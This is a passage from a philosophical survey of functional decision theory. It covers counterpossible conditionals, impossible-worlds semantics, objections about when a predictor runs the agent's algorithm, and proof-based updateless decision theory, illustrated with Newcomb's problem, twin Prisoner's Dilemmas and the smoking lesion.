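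Vacuism would prevent FDT from ranking acts usefully. If an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, vacuism implies that it would have received $0 if A(x) had been "both boxes", and also $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. Expected utility weights each outcome by the probability that the act would lead to it. All four probabilities are 1, so two-boxing is worth $2,002,000, compared with $1,000,000 for one-boxing. If the agent had actually been a two-boxer, one-boxing would have been worth $2,002,000 and two-boxing $1,000. Whichever output the program returns, the other looks better. These figures can't be used to rank the acts because the four probabilities add up to 4.

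Williamson stresses that a counterpossible can be true without being trivial or uninformative. He accepts that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5. But Andrew Wiles could not have used this conditional to shorten his proof, because nobody had grounds for asserting it until the theorem was proved. Similarly, a vacuist could tell the agent to rely only on conditionals that it can establish without first working out which output is impossible. An agent that searches for proofs of what follows from each output does something like this. But then a conditional's truth is not enough to guide the choice, and the decision theory needs a separate account of which true conditionals the agent should use.

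### Worlds where arithmetic is false

Nolan's alternative keeps Lewis's method but adds impossible worlds, where contradictions or mathematical falsehoods can be true. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple version. At possible worlds, the truth of a complex sentence is determined by the truth of its parts, following the usual rules of logic. At impossible worlds, we can assign truth or falsity to each sentence separately, so a sentence can be true without its consequences being true. For each supposition A, a relation picks out the worlds that are like ours except that A is true. "If A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true at all of those worlds.

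Impossible-worlds semantics allows some counterpossibles to be false, which FDT needs and vacuism rules out. In one impossible world, A(x) is "both boxes", the predictor has forecast two-boxing, and the opaque box is empty. If the relation picks out only worlds like that one, two-boxing would have paid only $1,000. But there is also an impossible world where A(x) is "both boxes" and the box is full, and another where the box contains a round square. The semantics doesn't determine which counterpossibles are false, so FDT has to rely on its graph for that.

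Berto and colleagues say that context determines what we hold fixed. This is reasonable in ordinary conversation, since speakers usually know what they are discussing. It helps less in decision theory, where people who agree on every detail of Newcomb's problem still disagree about whether to hold the forecast fixed.

Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno have proposed a more definite rule, which Williamson describes and criticizes. One impossible world is closer to ours than another if it contains fewer sentences that conflict with the relevant background facts. If the numbers are equal, the closer world preserves more of the implications a speaker could recognize without empirical evidence. Williamson doubts that counting sentences can measure closeness, especially when both worlds contain infinitely many. The rule also seems to favour CDT's answer. Suppose the agent takes one box, which is full.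 A world where only A(x) changes conflicts with fewer background facts than one where the forecast and the box's contents change too. To avoid this result, FDT's supporters would have to count the link between agent and predictor among the background facts, and give it more weight than the fact that the box is full.

Many who accept impossible worlds add the condition that any possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one, so that counterfactuals with possible antecedents keep their usual truth values. In their survey of earlier work, Huang and Wen credit Rohan French with a related result, that a suitable translation turns every theorem of the vacuist logic into a theorem of the non-vacuist one. French, Patrick Girard and David Ripley have also developed theories of counterpossibles within classical logic, so someone can allow some counterpossibles to be false and still reason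 classically about the actual world.

The same condition explains why in FDT we have to suppose a different output instead of a different bodily movement. The agent's body takes both boxes in some possible worlds, so if we supposed that movement, we would consider only those worlds, and A(x) is still "one box" in all of them.

Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, object to treating all impossible worlds as equally lawless. Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but we can suppose that it had atomic number 50 and go on reasoning in the usual way, for example by concluding that it would still be a metal. They divide worlds into three layers:

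- worlds that are possible in every sense
- worlds that violate facts about the nature of things but obey classical logic
- worlds where logic itself fails

In the first version of their system, a supposition might still pick out no worlds, which would make every conditional with that supposition as its antecedent vacuously true. A second version requires each supposition to pick out at least one world.

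If we count arithmetic as part of logic, the world in which A(x) is "both boxes" belongs in the lawless layer, where the agent can't draw conclusions. If we don't, it can go in the middle layer, where classical reasoning still works. But the axioms of arithmetic and the code of A together imply that A(x) is "one box", so at least one of them must be false in that world. Huang and Wen's system doesn't determine which, and the answer affects what the predictor would have calculated.

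Schwarz raises a related objection about probabilities. An agent that supposes a false output presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, since it needs arithmetic to add up its winnings, but basic arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. The agent would then give probability 1 to some statements and probability 0 to something that follows from them, which violates the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives expected utility from conditions on preferences and beliefs, also applies to FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes that supposing an act leaves the agent's probabilities coherent. The agent could restore coherence by giving up some arithmetic, but it would again have to decide how much.

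### Are the intuitions reliable?

Williamson thinks the apparent counterexamples to vacuism come from a mental shortcut for assessing conditionals, which is normally reliable but gives wrong answers in unusual cases. As Berto and colleagues describe it, someone who accepts "if A, then B" automatically rejects "if A, then not B". For example, we accept that the sick children would not have cared, so we reject the claim that they would have. The shortcut fails when A is impossible, because according to vacuism both conditionals are then true.

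This could undermine the intuitive case for FDT. If Williamson is right, a one-boxer who correctly says "if my algorithm had returned 'both boxes', the box would have been empty" is wrong to then deny that it would have been full. *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* (2026) explains the wider worry that the errors such shortcuts produce feel just as intuitive as the truths, so a philosopher who builds a theory to fit every intuition may be fitting it to errors.

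Berto and colleagues reply that people don't follow the shortcut consistently. Suppose it were both raining and not raining. It seems true that it would be raining and true that it would not be raining, but false that it would be Tuesday and false that it would not be Tuesday. If people always rejected one conditional because they had accepted its opposite, they would not accept both of the first pair or reject both of the second.

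This is good evidence that the shortcut isn't a complete explanation, but it doesn't establish FDT's conditionals. The claim about Hobbes is easy to assess because the children's feelings have nothing to do with geometry. In Newcomb's problem, however, the two sides dispute whether the forecast has anything to do with A(x) in the relevant sense.

### How far does a change in mathematics spread?

In another of Nolan's examples, someone who is asked for 5 + 7 answers 11. It seems obvious that this answer would still have been wrong if 5 + 7 had been 13. Williamson points out that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and subtracting 1 eleven more times gives 0 = 1. The person gave 0 right answers, so they would also have given 1 right answer, and would therefore have got the sum right.

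Berto and colleagues reply that we have no reason to keep the rules of subtraction fixed when we suppose that a sum is different. To conclude that the answer would have been wrong, we need only the question, the answer and the fact that 11 is not 13. In other contexts, we do keep the rules fixed. A mathematician proving that there is no largest prime can suppose that p is the largest and show that p! + 1 would be both prime and composite, where p! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p. That proof needs addition and multiplication to stay as they are. Someone discussing a universe with finitely many numbers could instead say that if there were a largest number, there would be a largest prime. This requires giving up the rule that every number has a successor.

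Counterfactuals about numbers also appear in debates over whether mathematics can explain physical events. Some North American cicadas emerge every 13 years, and one proposed explanation is that a prime cycle helps them avoid predators with shorter cycles. Predators that appear every two years, for example, are present at only every second emergence. The philosophers Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley have discussed what would have happened if 2 and 6 had also been factors of 13. An intuitive answer is that these predators would have been present at every emergence, so a 13-year cycle would not have protected the cicadas from them.

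The cicadas would be less safe only if the change spread from multiplication to addition. If 2 × 6 is 13 but addition stays the same, predators that return every two years still appear in years 12 and 14, and the cicadas are as safe as before. If six twos also add up to 13, the predators appear in year 13. But under ordinary addition six twos make 12, so we would have to revise enough of addition to avoid 12 = 13. The conclusion about the cicadas therefore depends on changing addition for the predators without changing it everywhere.

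FDT also needs a supposition that changes the predictor's calculation but not the value of the prize. We can write 0 for taking one box and 1 for taking both. If A(x) is actually 0 and we suppose that it is 1 while keeping the rest of arithmetic, we get 0 = 1. Multiplying by a million gives $0 = $1,000,000, so it no longer matters whether the box is full.

The difficulty is greater if Williamson is right that all non-epistemic counterfactuals allow us to swap names for the same thing. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, so if a rocket would have hit Hesperus, it would have hit Phosphorus. "A(x)" and "0" also stand for the same number, in every possible world, so swapping them turns "if A(x) were 1" into "if 0 were 1".

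Berto and colleagues deny that two names for the same thing can always be swapped within an impossible supposition. If the Morning Star were not the Evening Star, astronomers would be badly mistaken, but swapping the names gives "the Morning Star is not the Morning Star", which would be a mistake in logic. Restricting swaps lets FDT suppose that A(x) is 1, when A(x) is in fact 0, without supposing that 0 is 1. But "the output of the agent's program" and "the output of the predictor's copy" also describe one number, and FDT needs the second to change whenever the first does. If swapping is never allowed, FDT loses its reason for changing the forecast, and if it is always allowed, FDT is back to supposing that 0 = 1.

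### The opponent who copies 80% of the time

For an exact copy, one could stipulate that every run of the same program changes together. Soares and Fallenstein give a harder case, a Prisoner's Dilemma opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In their graph, arrows run to the opponent's act from the agent's algorithm and from a random variable X, which determines whether the opponent copies the agent's act or does the opposite. With the earlier payoffs, the expected value of cooperating is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and that of defecting is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so an FDT agent that uses this graph cooperates.

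Now suppose the opponent's program never mentions A. It follows its own rule of thumb, which has agreed with A in 80% of past games, and the agent thinks the rule is 80% likely to recommend cooperation this time. If the rule's output would have been the same whatever A returned, the values are different:

| If A had returned something else, the opponent's act would have | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
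|---|---|---|
| followed A with 80% reliability | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| stayed the same | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The record of past games could be identical in the two cases, but the agent should cooperate in one and defect in the other. Suppose it isn't sure which case it is in, and let c be its probability that a change in A would spread to the opponent. Cooperating gains 0.2 if the change spreads and loses 1 if it doesn't, so the agent should cooperate only if 0.2c > 1 − c, which means c must be above 5/6, or about 83%. Small doubts about counterpossibles can therefore change what an FDT agent does. If the opponent would match the agent exactly when the change spread, c would only have to be above one half.

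Most real predictors probably fall between these two cases. Soares and Fallenstein ask what happens to programs that correlate with the agent's without referring to it, and to agents that rely on an imperfect model of it. Testing whether two programs compute the same function would not settle this, because a program that copies A 80% of the time does not compute A. If the opponent generates the random variable X by calculating, say, a digit of π, then X is also a fixed mathematical fact, and the agent must hold it constant while changing A(x). If X changed too, the opponent might copy one of the agent's outputs and reverse the other.

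The change could also affect A's outputs on other inputs. Schwarz asks whether an agent that supposes a different output for one problem can hold fixed what FDT returns for other problems. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and that supposing "take $5" would also change its output in an unrelated problem in a way that gains it $100. FDT would then recommend taking the $5 because of the $100. Holding every other output fixed avoids this, but a function that differs from A on exactly one input might need quite different code, because a short program treats similar inputs in similar ways.

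Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. They add that an FDT agent needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, about how predictions would change if its output did, and that people seem to manage this fairly well. But the mathematicians' example shows only that people can reason about a claim *before* they know it is impossible. FDT is supposed to give the same advice to an agent that already knows what it will do.

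Some counterpossibles still seem true after their antecedents are proved false. Soares and Fallenstein observe that internet cryptography would fail if P equalled NP, that is, roughly, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. This would still seem right after a proof that P and NP differ. Even so, Soares and Fallenstein are less optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares. They ask which laws of logic a program would violate by returning an output it doesn't return, and say it is unclear whether such questions are meaningful.

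### Does everyone have to imagine the impossible?

FDT's reliance on impossible suppositions is no reason to prefer CDT if CDT relies on them too. In the exchange MIRI published, Soares says every deterministic agent relies on them. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT agents imagine the wrong ones. When a CDT agent supposes that it takes a different number of boxes, it imagines a different act but the same output from its decision function. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 when it adds 6288 and 1048, while the sum is still 7336.

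Schwarz replies that causal decision theorists make no such supposition. To consider what would happen if someone took one box, they imagine a situation where the person's decision function outputs one-boxing. This situation is possible, he says, and the versions of CDT that Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms developed don't appeal to impossible propositions.

Whether this is right depends on what "the person's decision function" means. If it means the particular function A, a situation where A(x) has a different value is as impossible for CDT as for FDT. If it means whichever function the person is running, the situation is possible, but the person in it is running a different function. CDT can also leave A(x) unchanged and suppose that something interferes between the calculation and the act. The calculator comparison helps CDT here, since a calculator with a faulty circuit can display 3159, and the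 example is contradictory only because it specifies a "working" calculator.

CDT can therefore avoid impossible suppositions by changing either the hardware or the program. Soares is right that a full description of a deterministic agent and its world contradicts every act but one. But a full description of any world, deterministic or not, contradicts every false statement about it, such as "it rained yesterday" if it didn't. We normally deal with this by letting part of the description change. That doesn't help with "A(x) is 'both boxes'", which contradicts arithmetic however much of the physical description we give up. This is an additional problem for FDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles is FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

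Soares's argument is more persuasive if we consider the purpose of deliberation. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), another output may seem conceptually possible to the agent before it chooses, even though it is physically and logically impossible. The agent is trying to find out what its calculation should conclude, and learning what would happen if a circuit failed afterwards doesn't obviously answer that. Supposing a fault or different code can be consistent and still be a poor guide to what to do. For the program that bets on its own output, either supposition makes the losing bet look like it would win.

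### A possible substitute

Schwarz wonders why FDT needs to suppose a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem. This is an ordinary possibility, since such agents could exist, whatever decision theory they follow.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent asks how well it would do if it ran some other function f instead of its actual function d. They reject it because the predictor in Newcomb's problem has predicted d. For the prediction to match the act, the agent would have to imagine that everyone who predicts d does so as if d behaved like f, which again means supposing that d returns an output it cannot return.

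This rejection is too quick for some predictors. Suppose the predictor scanned the agent's code yesterday. If the machine had contained f then, the predictor would have scanned f and correctly forecast its act, without any change to arithmetic. The agent only has to suppose a difference that began before the scan, which defenders of contingent free choice already allow. The same approach works for twins if one is a copy of the other, or both are copies of a common original, because a different original would have changed both twins.

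It does not work when the two programs have no shared history. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine calculators on opposite sides of the universe, built by humans and by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. If the two civilizations had each written the same decision program, replacing one copy with f would leave the other running d. An agent that supposed only that its own copy was replaced would hold its distant twin's act fixed and defect, while under FDT it would cooperate.

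## When does a prediction depend on the agent's own algorithm?

An FDT agent cooperates with a distant twin because both run the same decision program. Applying the theory requires knowing which physical processes implement the agent's function, but most ways of predicting people don't seem to involve running their decision procedure.

### Two calculators and a minus sign

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines two calculators, one of ours and one from a foreign land. They are identical except that the foreign one shows a minus sign when ours doesn't, and omits it when ours does. Given 2 + 3, ours displays 5 and the foreign one displays −5. If the minus sign means the same thing there as it does here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then negates the result,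 so the two run different algorithms. But if people there use a minus sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators just add.

MacAskill thinks that a physical process runs an algorithm only relative to some interpretation of its inputs and outputs. Even when a predictor simulates the agent, FDT would recommend one box under one interpretation and both boxes under another. The problem is worse under most theories of physical computation, which count a process as running an algorithm if its states can be mapped onto the algorithm's states, because many such mappings exist. If part of the US economy mirrored the agent's algorithm, supposing a different output would mean supposing a different economy as well as a different prediction.

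The minus sign is the easier of these two cases. Suppose the predictor's computer prints −1 where the agent's program would print 1, and the machine that fills the boxes reads −1 as "one box". The machine puts the same money in the boxes whatever we take the symbol to mean. FDT requires only a fixed translation between the two outputs, which the calculators have.

The economy is a harder case because almost any process can be matched to any other after the fact if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. One commenter in a 2026 debate about FDT proposed that two processes run the same algorithm if knowing one's output helps work out the other's. To distinguish this from mere correlation, the commenter described twins whose programs are written in two languages that differ only in swapping capital and lower-case letters. Each twin can prove that translating a program from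 one language to the other never changes what it does. Without such a proof, the test is too broad, since knowing a person's genes can also help work out what they will do.

### A gene and a simulation

MacAskill suggested that a predictor might rely on nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Or the predictor might paint the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and will make the box hard to leave behind. On the most natural reading, FDT treats such forecasts as mere correlations and recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. Demski suggested that FDT's supporters could accept this. MacAskill replied that the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

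Suppose two predictors are each right 99% of the time about one-boxers and 99% of the time about two-boxers. One simulates the agent, and the other tests for a gene that inclines people to take both boxes. Let p be the agent's probability, before it chooses, that the opaque box is full.

| What the agent supposes | Predictor simulates the agent | Predictor reads a gene |
|---|---|---|
| It learns that its output is "one box" | $990,000 | $990,000 |
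| It learns that its output is "both" | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| It sets its output to "one box" | $990,000 | p × $1,000,000 |
| It sets its output to "both" | $11,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

Conditioning on the output uses only the joint probabilities of output and forecast, which are the same for both predictors. The gene influences which function a person's brain computes, though it cannot change what a given function returns. By learning its output, the agent learns what kind of algorithm it has, and so which gene it probably carries.

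The last two rows differ because they also rely on a graph. In the simulator's graph, an arrow runs from the agent's algorithm to the forecast, while in the gene reader's graph, arrows run from the gene to both the algorithm and the forecast. FDT's advice depends on which graph is right, which cannot be determined from the frequencies alone.

The smoking lesion shows why FDT's supporters cannot just condition on the algorithm's output and accept the result. The case is like Spohn's, except that a lesion instead of a gene causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smoking itself is harmless, so almost everyone agrees that a person who enjoys it should smoke, and FDT's supporters object to EDT because it recommends abstaining. But an agent that conditions on its algorithm returning "smoke" also abstains, because it treats that output as a sign of the lesion.

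In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog considers patching the theory by counting only what the agent's output indicates about other algorithms. A lesion is not an algorithm, so the agent could ignore it and smoke. But suppose the lesion does nothing, and a program scans people for it, damages the health of those who have it and makes them more likely to smoke. The agent's output is now evidence about another algorithm's output, so under the patched theory the agent should abstain.

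### A tiny change in the predictor

FDT treats the simulator and the gene reader differently, so its advice has to change somewhere between them. MacAskill's first objection to this starts with a case in which a physical process S, such as a lesion, causes people to one-box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Suppose instead that the money appears because someone inspects S and fills the box for people who will one-box. MacAskill presumes that FDT will now recommend one-boxing, because this person is making predictions, but it seems arbitrary that a causal chain should matter more when it passes through a person.

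FDT's supporters can deny that their theory switches here. Someone who inspects a lesion, like someone who reads a gene, doesn't compute the agent's function, and FDT's advice depends on whether anything does. The second version of the objection is harder to answer. MacAskill imagines a long series of cases in which S gradually becomes more complicated, until it is a full predictor that works through the agent's reasoning. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one.

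A switch in advice can be reasonable. EDT switches from two-boxing to one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, the point at which the two choices have equal value. In MacAskill's series, however, accuracy could stay at 99% throughout, and FDT's comparison would still jump from a $1,000 advantage for two-boxing to a $979,000 advantage for one-boxing. An agent that was unsure whether S ran its algorithm could weight the two figures by its confidence, so its estimate would change smoothly as that confidence grew. But this helps only if there is a fact about whether S runs the agent's algorithm, and the calculator example was meant to show that there isn't.

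### Predictors that are not exact copies

Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT gives no advice unless the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's algorithm. A realistic simulation would use a somewhat different algorithm that reliably agrees with the agent's. If the agent's algorithm returns "one box", applying FDT requires knowing what the predictor's algorithm would have returned if the agent's had returned "both". Each output is a fixed mathematical fact, and Bentham's Bulldog sees nothing that could determine how changing one would affect the other. The same difficulty arises between a person and their brother, or between two successive versions of an AI model.

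Some commenters replied that causal theories have a similar gap. Pearl explains causation through interventions, but intervention is itself a causal notion. Lewis's account needs a ranking of possible worlds by closeness, and it is not obvious what makes a ranking correct. Their point about definitions is fair, but researchers can still test causal claims by experiment.

Another exchange concerned two predictors who make the same forecast about everyone. One reads a gene, and the other runs a simulation that is wrong about exactly the people whose choice doesn't match their gene. Bentham's Bulldog says that FDT recommends taking two boxes against the first predictor and one box against the second, which seems absurd. A commenter answered that FDT recommends taking two boxes against both. If the simulated choice always follows the gene, even when the agent's decision theory leads to a different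 choice, the decision theory has no influence on the simulation.

That answer is right if the simulation would always have followed the gene. If the two have matched only by coincidence among the people tested so far, the simulation may still depend on the agent's algorithm, and one-boxing may be the right choice under FDT.

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a Prisoner's Dilemma against someone who has been psychologically identical to the agent until now, and who defects. If the agent defects too, the two seem to run the same algorithm, so FDT recommends cooperating. If the agent cooperates, they seem to run different algorithms, so FDT recommends defecting. This circle appears only if we judge whether two algorithms are the same by whether their outputs match on this occasion. Two deterministic programs with the same code and input will produce the same output, and we can know this before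 either has finished. To apply FDT to people, we need some equivalent of comparing their code.

### Looking for a match

A response to the essay in July 2026 proposed a modified theory, pragmatic FDT, that tries to do without a definition of "same algorithm". The agent looks for a translation between its own decision process and some other process. Let A be the agent's function and B the other one. A reversible rule i translates A's inputs into B's, and a reversible rule o translates the outputs. The processes match if

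B(i(x)) = o(A(x))

for every input x that the translation covers. For the two calculators, i leaves the input alone and o reverses the sign. The translation need not cover everything. Two negotiators might match only in how they respond to a very low offer.

The agent then decides in four stages. Suppose it faces Newcomb's problem, thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the predictor simulated it accurately.

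1. It works out what CDT recommends, as a default. Taking both boxes is worth $501,000.
2. It searches for processes that might match its own and estimates how likely each match is. Here it finds the possible simulation.
3. For each possible match, it finds the policy that would be best if the other process followed the same policy. It weights this by the probability of the match, and otherwise assumes that the world is as CDT describes it. One-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $500,000 = $550,000.
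4. It adopts the best policy from the third stage if that beats the default. Otherwise it does what CDT recommends. Here it takes one box.

With these figures, one-boxing beats the default whenever the chance of a match is above 0.2%, so the agent needs very little confidence that the predictor is simulating it.

To find matches, the agent can compare source code, test whether the two processes diverge on a wide range of inputs, or run randomized trials on the predictor. Such tests can distinguish the gene reader from the simulator. If we put $2 million in the transparent box, the agent will take both boxes. A good simulator will predict this change, but a gene reader's prediction will stay the same. The gene therefore fails to match, so pragmatic FDT takes both boxes against the gene reader, and it also smokes in the smoking lesion problem.

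The US economy is also less of a threat, because the agent can act on a match only if it understands the translation well enough to gain from it. Nobody has found a useful translation between a person's decisions and the economy.

Pragmatic FDT accepts MacAskill's discontinuity and adds to it. If a predictor goes only by nationality, the agent takes both boxes, and a Scot who does so will probably leave with $1,001,000. The agent also usually takes both boxes against a shrewd human judge of character, because the judge's instincts track the agent's reasoning too loosely. Against a simulator, it takes one box. If the agent can tell whether it is inside the simulation, it takes one box there and both in reality, which again yields $1,001,000.

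The proposal's author concedes several failures:

- The agent may overlook a real match and fall back on CDT, so two agents in the same situation can choose differently because one is better at searching.
- It may find a policy that would pay well but that it cannot carry out, such as appearing completely trustworthy to a stranger.
- It must not assume that it can find every match that exists, since someone could set up a case where a match exists only if the agent fails to find it.
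- A predictor who rewards agents for choosing their second-best option instead of their best will defeat it.

Falling back on CDT also makes pragmatic FDT exploitable. The seller who offered boxes for $1 each made money from CDT agents with forecasts that were only 75% accurate. If she predicts from a buyer's age and habits, a pragmatic FDT agent finds no match, uses CDT, and loses money to her as well.

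The proposal is also meant to avoid impossible suppositions, but its third stage still requires supposing that the agent's function and its match both returned a different output. For a fixed program, this supposition is as impossible as before. Pragmatic FDT answers part of Bentham's Bulldog's challenge by giving a testable rule for how far the change should spread, but it does not explain what makes the rule correct.

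### Physical and logical models of the twins

MacDermott and colleagues trace the disagreement to the requirement that a causal model specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. In most decision problems, the story makes both obvious. In the twin problem, intervening could mean changing what the shared code does on one machine or on every machine, and the two readings produce different graphs.

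The physical model represents a change on one machine and has an arrow from the source code to each twin's policy. The logical model represents a change on every machine and has an arrow from the agent's policy to the twin's. Both models imply that the twins always act alike, so an EDT agent cooperates under either. A CDT agent uses the physical model and defects, whether it chooses a single act or a whole policy. An agent that intervenes on its policy cooperates only if it uses the logical model.

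Experiments can establish the physical model. Researchers could find similar agents in the same situation, assign each an act or a policy at random, and record the results, as long as the predictor could not foresee the assignments. EDT needs only observed frequencies. For the logical model, MacDermott and colleagues say nobody can yet describe, even in principle, an experiment that would reveal what depends on what. They call this FDT's epistemic problem.

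They suggest that a version of EDT that conditions on the agent's policy rather than on its observations is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It one-boxes even when both boxes are transparent, cooperates with twins, and needs no logical model. It seems to differ from FDT only on problems such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider poorly defined.

### Changing which theory people follow

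Sjölander asks whether the forecast would change if someone made the agent follow a different decision theory, a question that an ordinary experiment could answer. His model includes the agent's theory as a variable, with an arrow from the theory to the forecast if, for example, the theory affects eye movements, body language or brain activity that the predictor measures.

Let x be the small prize and z the large one. A population's average payoff is

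x × (share who take both boxes) + z × (1 − share whom the predictor expects to take both).

Everyone takes both boxes under CDT and, if the predictor is accurate enough, one box under EDT. Δ is again the increase in the probability of a two-box forecast under CDT, and CDT's advantage in average payoff is x − zΔ. One-boxing theories therefore do better when Δ is above x/z, which is 0.001 for the standard prizes. For example, if the predictor expects two-boxing from 50% of people when they follow EDT and from 50.2% when they follow CDT, the average payoff is $500,000 under EDT and $499,000 under CDT.

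EDT applies the same ratio to a correlation. It recommends one box when the probability of a two-box forecast is more than 0.001 higher for two-boxers than for one-boxers. For the gene reader who is right 99% of the time, this difference is 0.98, but Δ is zero because changing someone's decision theory does not change their genes. For an equally accurate simulator, the difference and Δ are both 0.98. Sjölander's measure therefore separates the two predictors, which conditioning cannot do. It also gives the usual answer in the smoking lesion problem, where the decision theory affects the outcome only through the act. Sjölander proves that in such cases CDT does at least as well as EDT if agents' beliefs are correct.

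But a forecast can depend on the agent's decision theory even if the predictor doesn't compute the agent's choice. The predictor might just see books about FDT on the agent's shelves and expect the agent to take one box. An agent who owned those books but took both boxes would receive $1,001,000. Sjölander excludes such cases by assuming that two theories with the same recommendation always lead to the same forecasts.

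### From the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem

In August 2026, Neal asked how a predictor could actually work. He started with the ordinary smoking lesion problem, where the lesion creates a desire for cigarettes. Eells's appeal to self-knowledge, known as the tickle defence, works in this case. A person who notices the desire already has the evidence about the lesion that smoking would provide, so EDT also recommends smoking.

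The tickle defence is unavailable in Neal's second case, because nobody can detect the lesion by noticing a desire. Everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless. The lesion instead makes people more likely to use a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks people should still smoke. He argues that an EDT agent would pay a small fee to be tested for the lesion, and would then smoke whatever the result. Arif Ahmed replies to a similar argument about Newcomb's problem that the agent faces different problems before and after the test, so different choices can be rational.

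The third case is an impersonal Newcomb problem. The predictor surveys a population and makes the same forecast for everyone, filling all the opaque boxes if most people take one box. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, and at first consider both equally likely. If a participant who regards herself as typical takes one box, her probability that one-boxers are the majority becomes

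0.5R ÷ (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R.

With an R of 0.8, EDT recommends one box. But everyone in the population finds the same amount in the opaque box, so every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer. The case also shows a limit of Sjölander's measure. A policy-maker who could change the whole population's theory before the survey would choose EDT, because everyone would then get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, but a participant who changes only her own theory after the survey doesn't affect the forecast.

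The fourth case is the standard Newcomb problem, with forecasts based on categories of people. Neal shows that such a predictor could be fairly accurate. Suppose 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger group. It then correctly predicts the choices of 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, which is more than enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. Neal recommends taking both boxes, for the same reason that he recommends smoking. The forecast and the choice have common causes, such as upbringing or religion, which the choice doesn't affect.

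Neal's advice changes when the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts in detail. He assumes that such a simulation would be conscious, so the participant might be the simulation, as in the defence of refusing blackmail. Suppose she gives this a probability of one half and cares about what the real person wins. Taking one box then costs $1,000 if she is real and gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated. The average gain is $499,500, so even CDT recommends one box.

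Neal thus distinguishes predictions based on categories from those based on simulations without supposing that any function returns a different output. But his view has a discontinuity like the one MacAskill describes, because its advice changes once a simulation becomes conscious. If a detailed simulation had no experiences, Neal would treat it like a forecast based on categories and take both boxes. FDT would still take one, because the simulation would compute the participant's choice.

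## Can an agent work out its options by proving what follows from them?

FDT needs a graph showing what depends on the agent's algorithm, and nobody has a general method for drawing one. An alternative is to describe the whole situation as a computer program and let the agent prove theorems about what follows from each of its possible outputs. If the situation contains a copy of the agent, a proof about the payoff will account for the copy, even if nobody has identified it as one.

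### Searching from the best outcome down

In one version of updateless decision theory (UDT), FDT's predecessor, the agent works out its options by proving what follows from them. Soares and Fallenstein describe this version using two deterministic programs. The agent returns an act A(), and the environment, which contains the agent, returns a payoff V. The agent has the source code of both.

The agent reasons in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can prove statements about what a program returns. The agent looks for proofs of conditionals of the form

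A() = a → V = v.

The arrow is the weakest kind of "if". The conditional is false only when the agent does a and the payoff is not v.

Proof-based UDT starts with the best possible payoff and checks each act in turn. If PA proves that taking an act implies getting this payoff, the agent returns that act. If PA proves this for none of the acts, the agent moves on to the next-best payoff. If it runs out of payoffs, it returns the first act on its list.

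In the twin dilemma, the possible payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the agent stops at its third check:

| Payoff | Act | Does PA prove that the act implies the payoff? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cooperate | No, because the twin would cooperate too | Continues |
| 3 | Defect | No, because the twin would defect too | Continues |
| 2 | Cooperate | Yes | Cooperates |

The proof in the last row is short. Both players run the same program, so if A() is "cooperate", both cooperate and V is 2. The agent would also cooperate with a twin written in another programming language, as long as PA could prove that the two programs always return the same act.

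### When every conditional is provable

The two "no" answers in the table need further support. If PA could prove that the agent will not cooperate, it could also prove, by the principle of explosion, both that cooperating yields 3 and that cooperating yields 42.

Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which this method fails. Suppose the acts High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and we use the method to advise a program whose entire code is "return Low". PA can prove from the code that A() is not Med, so it can prove that Med yields 3. If the search considers Med before High, it picks Med as the best act. PA can prove just as easily that High yields 1. So once PA can prove what a program does, we can't use the method to work out what the program would have received from another act.

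An agent that applies the method to itself is safer. Suppose PA could prove that the agent will not cooperate with its twin. PA could then also prove that if the agent cooperates, it gets 3. But this is the first conditional on the agent's list, so the agent would cooperate, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA proves only truths, it cannot prove that the agent will not cooperate.

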